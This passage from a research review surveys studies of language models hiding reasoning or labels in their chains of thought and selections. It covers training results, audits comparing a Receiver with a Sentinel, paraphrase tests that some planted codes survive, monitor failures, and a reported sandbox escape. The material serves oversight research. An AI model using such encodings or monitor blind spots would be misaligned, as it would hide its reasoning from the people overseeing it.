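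Reinforcement learning gave the same order of difficulty. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training on steganographic reasoning, which combines the two, it still got only 69% of the values right in a task where guessing gives 50%. When the model could devise its own way of hiding the values, it reached 98% for encoded reasoning and 99% for messaging, but stayed between 54% and 59% for steganographic reasoning.

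The model may have failed only because it never found a method that worked. Schulz and colleagues therefore also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on correct examples and doesn't have to discover a method itself. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to get 95% of the hidden values right.

| Model | Remainders: messaging | Remainders: reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: reasoning |
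|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven combinations and took between 2.4 and 20 times as long as messaging. Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. Two of the five failures are inconclusive, because the researchers stopped those runs after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed.

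Progress was also uneven. For the first 4,300 training steps, the Qwen model got no nine-step sequence of remainders completely right. The share it got completely right stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, then passed 90% within about 900 steps. A developer who tested for the ability at step 9,000 would have found almost no complete hidden computations.

Schulz and colleagues suspect that the task is hard because the model must do several things at once, though their experiments did not test this. To write the next word, the model has to read back its last hidden value, compute the next one, find a way to record it and continue a sensible answer to the request. Messaging and encoded reasoning each require only part of this work.

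### An earlier sign of hidden reasoning

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* found that models could not pass short messages past a monitor under standard conditions, but succeeded when they had an unmonitored scratchpad and could agree on a code. It also reported a small gain from hidden reasoning. GPT-4.5 tracked a direction through a series of turns with about 75.6% accuracy when the researchers asked it to encode its steps, compared with 72.1% when they did not.

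GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the encoding instructions explained the hidden task a second time, whereas the ordinary prompt did not. Adding this explanation to the ordinary prompt raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the models, so much of the apparent benefit of hiding the reasoning came from clearer instructions.

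Two models kept advantages of 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger repeat. But when the researchers decoded the text, it matched the hidden steps no better than chance, and answers with more accurate encodings were no more likely to be correct. The instruction may have led the models to work through the problem one move at a time without recording anything. Higher accuracy alone therefore does not show that hidden text carries the reasoning.

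### Arbitrary choices as a mask

Schulz and colleagues got a different result when they changed the request. They used a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The prompt asked the model to generate a series of random packings and report the best one. The hidden task was to track a value that switched between 0 and 1, which the model could record through its choice of items.

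Of nine models shown examples and tested on this with 24 hidden steps, only GPT-5.5 succeeded. It recorded all 24 values correctly and gave the right final value in 92% of cases. Without written reasoning, it was right in 46%, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of the other models' records fell to chance, in most cases within the first few steps.

A packing is literally a mask, since it marks each item as in or out. The weights and prices correspond to the values in a rationale, and they can be correct while the selection encodes other information. Five items allow 32 possible packings, so each packing can carry 5 bits. Twenty-four free choices of packing could in principle carry 120 bits, and the hidden task needs only 24.

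The packings are harder for a reader to question than a rationale. A highlighted full stop looks odd because a highlight is supposed to give a reason, but no particular choice looks out of place in packings that are supposed to be random. Random packings also remove most of the work that Schulz and colleagues think makes steganographic reasoning hard, because the request doesn't determine which items the model should try next. The task is then nearly the same as encoded reasoning. Schulz and colleagues point out that the records of AI agents at work are full of similar choices, such as variable names in a program.

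Reinforcement learning on the knapsack problem with nine hidden values to record took the Qwen model from chance to 100% within about twenty steps. In a more realistic version, the researchers rewarded only the final hidden answer, and the same model learned nothing in 40 steps. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 100% by step 30 and began to record the intermediate values correctly, even though it received no reward for them.

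This is the closest parallel to joint training of a selector and predictor, because rewarding only the result produced text that carried hidden information. The parallel is imperfect because the prompt had already described how to record the values, so the model did not have to invent a code, and because the text was not covert by the researchers' own standard. Its average suspicion rating was 5.2 and had fallen only to about 4 when training stopped.

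### Checking that the model used the text

A model could compute every step internally and write down the results without using the written values in later steps. To test whether the trained models did this, Schulz and colleagues replaced one written value with a wrong one and let the model continue. The later values should follow from the error if the model uses its own text, but return to the true sequence if it computes them afresh from the question.

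The two models trained on the knapsack problem followed the error in 84% and 71% of later values. For the smaller Qwen model trained on remainders, the result depended on where the error was. The model followed an error in the first value 2.5% of the time, an error in the fourth value 45% of the time, and errors in later values 80% to 95% of the time. It could apparently redo three or four steps internally but needed the text for longer sequences. The unsuccessful models had failed at about the same point, which supports this reading.

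Other models were less consistent. After an error, 43% of Nemotron-3-Super's values returned to the true remainders and 28% followed the error. For Inkling-Small, the figures were 24% and 53%. The rest of their values fitted neither sequence. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive, partly because a text with an inserted error is unlike anything the model would normally write.

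They did not run this test on GPT-5.5. The evidence for that model is the rise from 46% to 92%, but the comparison condition left out the knapsack answer entirely, so GPT-5.5 had much more text in which to compute when it solved the packing problem. The extra text alone could in principle explain some of the gain, although the perfect record of all 24 values makes it more likely that the model used what it had written.

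### Evidence from deployed models

Nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a deployed model when Schulz and colleagues published their results in 2026. GPT-5.5, a deployed model, did hide its reasoning, but it did so in its answer, and only because the researchers asked it to and showed it how. The lack of observations is weaker evidence against steganographic reasoning than it would be against encoded reasoning, because successful steganographic reasoning would look ordinary. Schulz and colleagues report that odd words recur in the chains of thought of OpenAI's o3, but visibly strange wording is not steganography and need not carry any reasoning.

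They list three possible explanations for the lack of observed cases: developers may put little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models may have too little control over it, or the ability may be hard to learn. Their experiments address only the last. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that frontier reasoning models had little control over their chains of thought. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control.

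Schulz and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what current models can learn, because they openly asked for the behaviour and used hidden tasks much simpler than planning to steal the model's own weights. This limit is less certain for the strongest models, because the researchers could run reinforcement learning only on small and medium-sized models. They tested frontier models only with examples in the prompt, the weakest of their three methods, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the knapsack problem with those examples alone.

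## Whether a monitor reading the text would notice

Schulz and colleagues judged whether answers were covert by having a monitor rate each one separately for material that served no purpose. Such a monitor can catch unreadable text, but it may miss a code made of selections, because every passage the model selects can be true and harmless. The encoding is in how the selections relate to the labels across many cases.

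### One transcript or twenty

Suppose a model reads patient records and diagnoses either pneumonia or a cold, which are equally common. Its chain of thought always mentions one irrelevant item, either the patient's height or hair colour. In the first transcript, it mentions the height and diagnoses pneumonia.

A monitor that doesn't know which item would stand for which diagnosis can't tell from this transcript whether the model is using a code. If it is, height is as likely to stand for a cold as for pneumonia, so the combination of height and pneumonia has a probability of one in four. If the model picks the item at random, the probability is also one in four. Reading the transcript more closely can't help, because it is equally likely in both cases.

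The second transcript is the first that counts as evidence, because it either repeats the pairing or breaks it. If the choice of item is unrelated to the diagnosis, the probability that n transcripts all fit one pairing, in either direction, is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

For 20 transcripts, this is 1 in 524,288. An unrelated selection would therefore match 20 labels perfectly about once in 524,000 sets.

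Weaker relations take more cases to establish. An unrelated selection matches at least 15 of 20 labels, or mismatches at least 15, about once in 24 sets, but it does the same for 75 of 100 labels less than once in a million. The monitor also has to account for how many patterns it tries. If it checks a thousand independent features of the text, such as punctuation or the order of topics, the chance that at least one matches all 20 labels by accident rises to about 1 in 500. Adding ten transcripts more than offsets this increase.

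In this example, a match between choices and labels proves encoding only because height and hair colour are unrelated to pneumonia. A model that quotes a high temperature whenever the record contains one will also choose differently for the two diagnoses, but because a high temperature is evidence of pneumonia. To tell these cases apart, the monitor needs the full records as well as the labels. It can then estimate how well the quoted values predict the diagnosis by themselves, as EVAL-X does. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time, so that it can stop an agent before it acts, can't make this comparison, however capable it is.

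### Comparing two readers

An auditor can look for hidden information without first guessing what form it takes. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, compares how much the same text helps a Receiver, which may know the code, and a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. A model reads back its own chain of thought, so in that case it is the Receiver.

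The auditor chooses a question with a known answer, gives both readers the same background X, and scores their answers, for example by accuracy. Each reader answers with the text Z and without it. If U is the best average score a reader can reach, the steganographic gap is

[U_rec(X, Z) − U_rec(X)] − [U_sen(X, Z) − U_sen(X)]

The first bracket is the value of the text to the Receiver, and the second is its value to the Sentinel. Suppose both readers have 50% accuracy without the text. If the text raises the Receiver's accuracy to 100% and the Sentinel's to 70%, the gap is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points. In the experiments on reasoning text, both models had to answer immediately, so they could not make up for an unhelpful text by reasoning at length.

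The gap closely resembles the difference between a select-then-predict system's own accuracy and its accuracy under EVAL-X. The system's predictor corresponds to the Receiver and the EVAL-X evaluator to the Sentinel. Neither has any background information besides the selection, so the scores without the text cancel out. For L2X's one-pixel selections from digit images, the gap would be 96.0 − 11.4 = 84.6 points.

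An ideal EVAL-X evaluator outputs P(y | x[S]), which depends only on the data, but the steganographic gap also depends on the Sentinel. If a better Sentinel can decode the text, the gap closes even though the text has not changed.

### A code that anyone can read

Anwar and colleagues built a case in which the gap should be zero. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarise loan applications and then decide each one from its summary alone, as in a select-then-predict system but with a written summary instead of an extract. In their artificial data, the correct decision was always to refuse English applicants and accept Welsh ones. A rule based on income and expenses was right only 70% of the time. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, and penalised any mention of nationality.

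The trained model made the correct decision about 90% of the time, so its summaries conveyed more than the finances did. But in the audit, an untrained copy of the model was as accurate as the trained one when given the same summaries, at 88%, because it could read the tone just as well. The gap between the two was therefore not positive.

A gap of zero therefore doesn't show that a text gives the real reasons for a decision. The summaries left out nationality, but their tone depended on it and revealed more about the decision than the stated finances supported, which is very close to encoding. When Anwar and colleagues asked the two models for the applicant's nationality instead, neither could extract it from the summaries. A monitor could have predicted these decisions well and still missed that nationality determined all of them.

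Longer training can turn such a public code into a private one. Anwar and colleagues report that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) saw this in the original version of the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues' model first used tone, but after many more training steps it used a code that gave it an advantage over an untrained model reading the same summaries. The conditions are much like those under which L2X learned its pixel code, because the second step receives only what the first passes on and the reward depends on the final decision.

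### Six planted codes

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues taught a 30-billion-parameter model six codes for nationality, one at a time, by training it on examples. The model learned to write coded summaries and to make decisions from them, and as the Receiver it was right 100% of the time for every code. The Sentinel, trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries, was right on 68.2% of new ones, close to the limit of about 70% for someone who knows only the finances.

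| What carried the code | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals in headings | 48% | 52 |
| Style of lists | 66% | 34 |
| Choice between two synonyms | 73% | 28 |
| Active or passive sentences | 74% | 27 |
| Added topics, such as missing collateral | 52% | 48 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 72% | 28 |

Each code hides one bit, the applicant's nationality. Since the Receiver is always right and the finances support 70%, we should expect a gap of about 30 points. Four results are close to this, but the codes based on headings and added topics gave much larger gaps.

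Anwar and colleagues suspected that the Sentinel did poorly on these summaries because their style was unfamiliar. The summaries with coded headings were long and cautiously worded, but the Sentinel had been trained on short lists, and it accepted nearly everyone regardless of their finances. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which narrowed the gap from 52 points to about 35.

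The same step did not help with the added topics. Anwar and colleagues noticed afterwards that these summaries contained invented categories of risk, which the Receiver had learned to ignore and the Sentinel had not. They conclude that the gap really is larger for this code. But they say Welsh applicants were always refused in this experiment, and the invented risks appeared only in Welsh summaries. A Sentinel that took those risks into account would have refused more Welsh applicants and so been right more often. Their explanation would work if Welsh applicants were always accepted, as in the seven-billion-parameter experiment. Some of the 48 points may still come from confusion over style.

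EVAL-X can also misjudge unfamiliar inputs, so Puli and colleagues trained their evaluator on a selector's own masks, randomly paired with inputs. For the loan summaries, an auditor could similarly train the Sentinel on texts in every style, with the style assigned at random. This is harder than listing a selector's masks, because the auditor must know which features of the text to vary.

### What a gap depends on

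The measured gap can be too large or too small. If the auditor's prompt fails to draw out the Sentinel's full ability, the text looks more coded than it is. If the Receiver performs below its ability, whether accidentally or deliberately, the text looks less coded than it is. A gap may also appear because the Sentinel is a weaker reader, so Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several Sentinels. A gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

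The choice of Sentinel made a large difference in an experiment with models that tracked a coin through a series of flips and wrote codewords for heads and tails. One model used two codewords, and another used those two plus two more. With the four-codeword model as the Receiver, a Sentinel that knew no codewords missed 92% of the usable information, while the two-codeword model missed 29% as the Sentinel. In a separate test on the two-codeword model's text, Sentinels given more time to think increasingly worked out what the codewords meant, and the gap in usable information shrank.

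The result of an audit depends as much on the auditor's question as on the Sentinel. In one test, the researchers scrambled the words in solutions to mathematics problems but left the numbers readable. As they scrambled more words, the gap for predicting the answer stayed near zero, but the gap for detecting whether the text mentioned being evaluated rose sharply. An auditor who asked only about the answers would have concluded that the text contained no hidden information.

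To find a selection code for a diagnosis, the auditor can ask both readers for the diagnosis and check their answers against the records. The method is less useful when nobody knows what a model might be hiding, because there is no answer to score. Anwar and colleagues propose asking a range of questions based on specific threats, but these would still miss a threat nobody had thought of. The method also misses information that the Receiver uses only after the test has ended.

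### Rewording the text

Another way to look for a code is to reword the text and see whether it still works. Roger published a test of this kind on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025. Anthropic has since used it to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, the test has three steps:

1. Collect chains of thought that led to right answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and have another model paraphrase them.
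2. Take two copies of the base model, as it was before the reinforcement learning. Train one on the original texts and the other on the paraphrases.
3. Compare the two copies on new problems. If the copy trained on the originals does better, the exact wording may have carried part of the reasoning.

The test assumes that paraphrasing removes a code and keeps the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues checked this on their six codes with two kinds of paraphrase. The light one, adapted from Roger's instructions, had to keep every detail, and the heavy one also had to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table shows how often the Receiver still made the correct decision.

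| What carried the code | After light rewording | After heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals in headings | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two synonyms | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Added topics | 100% | 95% |
| Reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Light rewording fully removed only one of the six codes. Heavy rewording worked much better on the first four, but may not have removed the synonym code. If the two nationalities were equally common, guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the 38% for synonyms is far enough below that to suggest the text still contained a signal. The paraphraser may have tended to swap each synonym for the other, which would reverse the code instead of removing it.

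The last two codes survived because they are part of the meaning, like a code made of false claims in an autoencoder's descriptions. Selection codes survive paraphrasing for the same reason. If a chain of thought says that a patient is 172 cm tall, a good paraphrase will still mention height and not hair colour.

Heavy rewording also damaged the content. A model compared 100 summaries for each code with their paraphrases and found that 12% to 24% of the paraphrases had lost or changed important information. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. In summaries without a code, the Sentinel's accuracy on applications that deserved refusal fell from 67% to 59%, apparently because vaguer language removed the unfavourable figures.

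Both outcomes of Roger's test are therefore ambiguous. If the two copies do equally well, the texts may contain no code, the code may have survived the rewording, or the base model may have failed to learn it from the examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the rewording may have removed a code or just some of the ordinary reasoning. Anwar and colleagues report that Roger had already pointed out such difficulties.

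The planted codes show that paraphrasing can fail to remove a hidden code, but not that it failed for Claude. Codes that arise during reinforcement learning may be less regular and easier to disrupt, and a mathematical solution leaves fewer choices about what to include than a loan summary does. A finding of no difference after paraphrasing is still evidence against any code that the same paraphraser reliably removes. An auditor can test which codes it removes by planting some first.

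Rewording can also translate a code instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase the coin texts so that they would be as useful to the Sentinel as to the Receiver, without changing the Receiver's answers. This nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the text more useful to the Sentinel. Like measuring the gap, the method requires a question with known answers.

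*Monitorability Is Trainable* instead changes the model that writes the text. Its method rewards chains of thought that carry information about the model's own output, and needs neither labels nor a monitor. The researchers tried it on three models whose chains had become harder to monitor, for instance because training had compressed them, and monitoring improved in all three. A first-word code could also earn the reward, since it carries complete information about the output. So the better evidence that the information became readable is that monitors made better predictions from it, including predictions of unsafe responses.

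### How well monitoring works in 2026

Reading the chain of thought clearly helps monitors detect ordinary misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors catch more this way than by reading only a model's actions, and that longer chains are usually easier to monitor. Frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. The advantage depends on how much the chain reveals, and Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that this advantage might be fragile.

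Monitoring may become less reliable if models learn to control what they write in their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. No frontier model complied in more than 15.4% of cases, and the lowest score was 0.1%. Models often wrote in the chain that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, which introduces the same set of tests, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome".

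Newer results soon undermined that reassurance. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, quotes OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. Astra could solve extra mathematics problems while working on something else, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made its task easier. The result also provides little evidence about selection codes, because a model that has already reached its answer internally can signal it by what it mentions, without writing out any reasoning.

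In November 2026, OpenAI examined what makes chains of thought harder to monitor. It measured this indirectly, by models' ability to control their chains of thought and their ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. This last ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for its link with text prediction in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

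Reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, but in OpenAI's March tests, one small open model lost more than 90% of its control during such training. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion in December. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026),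 the findings come from tests the institute runs before models are released.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, but they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

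Monitors that read only actions have become less reliable too. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, a closed environment for testing agents, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was tested without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

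A selection code would probably give an action monitor even less evidence, because the actions may look normal. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when, as here, the reasoning is the main clue.

A selector that encodes the label has to work out the label before it chooses what to show, and it has to control that choice. It therefore needs some form of the two abilities described above, solving a problem silently and following an instruction to avoid a word. The 2026 findings suggest that language models are becoming more capable of selection codes, but they don't show that any model uses one, because none of them measures whether a model's choice of words reveals its answer.

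### A direct test

None of these studies tested whether a chain-of-thought monitor would notice the code in a set of rationales known to encode the label. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, monitors noticed short hidden messages under standard conditions, but hiding a message in a text may leave traces that choosing between two true facts does not. Schulz and colleagues' random packings come closer to such a test because the selection carried the information, but their monitor judged each answer separately. The Sentinel in the loan experiments read texts with known codes, but its task was to decide on loans, not to look for a code.

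A direct test would start from records whose labels and relevant facts the researchers know. One selector would choose passages in a way that encodes the label. A second would choose the same passages equally often but independently of the label. The researchers would turn both sets of selections into otherwise similar chains of thought, sort them into sets of 20 or more from the same selector, and ask the monitor which sets contain a code. They would compare four conditions:

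1. The monitor reads one transcript at a time.
2. It reads the whole set together.
3. It also receives the full records and the true labels.
4. It can also compare its own predictions with those of a reader trained on the coded texts.

With two irrelevant items and an unknown pairing, a monitor in the first condition can't do better than guessing, as the calculation for a single transcript shows. A monitor that did better would have found some other difference between the two kinds of text, so this condition would test whether the researchers had matched them properly. The other conditions would show how much a monitor gains from each kind of access. The researchers would also need to measure false alarms on the uncoded sets, because a monitor that flags every text would catch every code.

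The test should also cover codes that are harder to recognise. In some sets, the selector would show plausible evidence for a label it has already predicted, and in others it would omit a control-flow feature. Planted codes may be unusually regular, so some sets should come from real systems. The film reviews for which Llama 3 quoted an adjective but not the ending would be suitable, because STRIPE-X has already detected encoding in them.

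If a monitor can find codes just by reading many transcripts together, developers could start checking for them in the logs they already keep. If it also needs the records and labels, the check belongs in a separate audit, since a monitor that has to approve an action within seconds won't have the true labels. If it fails even with the records and labels, statistical scores such as STRIPE-X would be a better choice than a model that reads the text.
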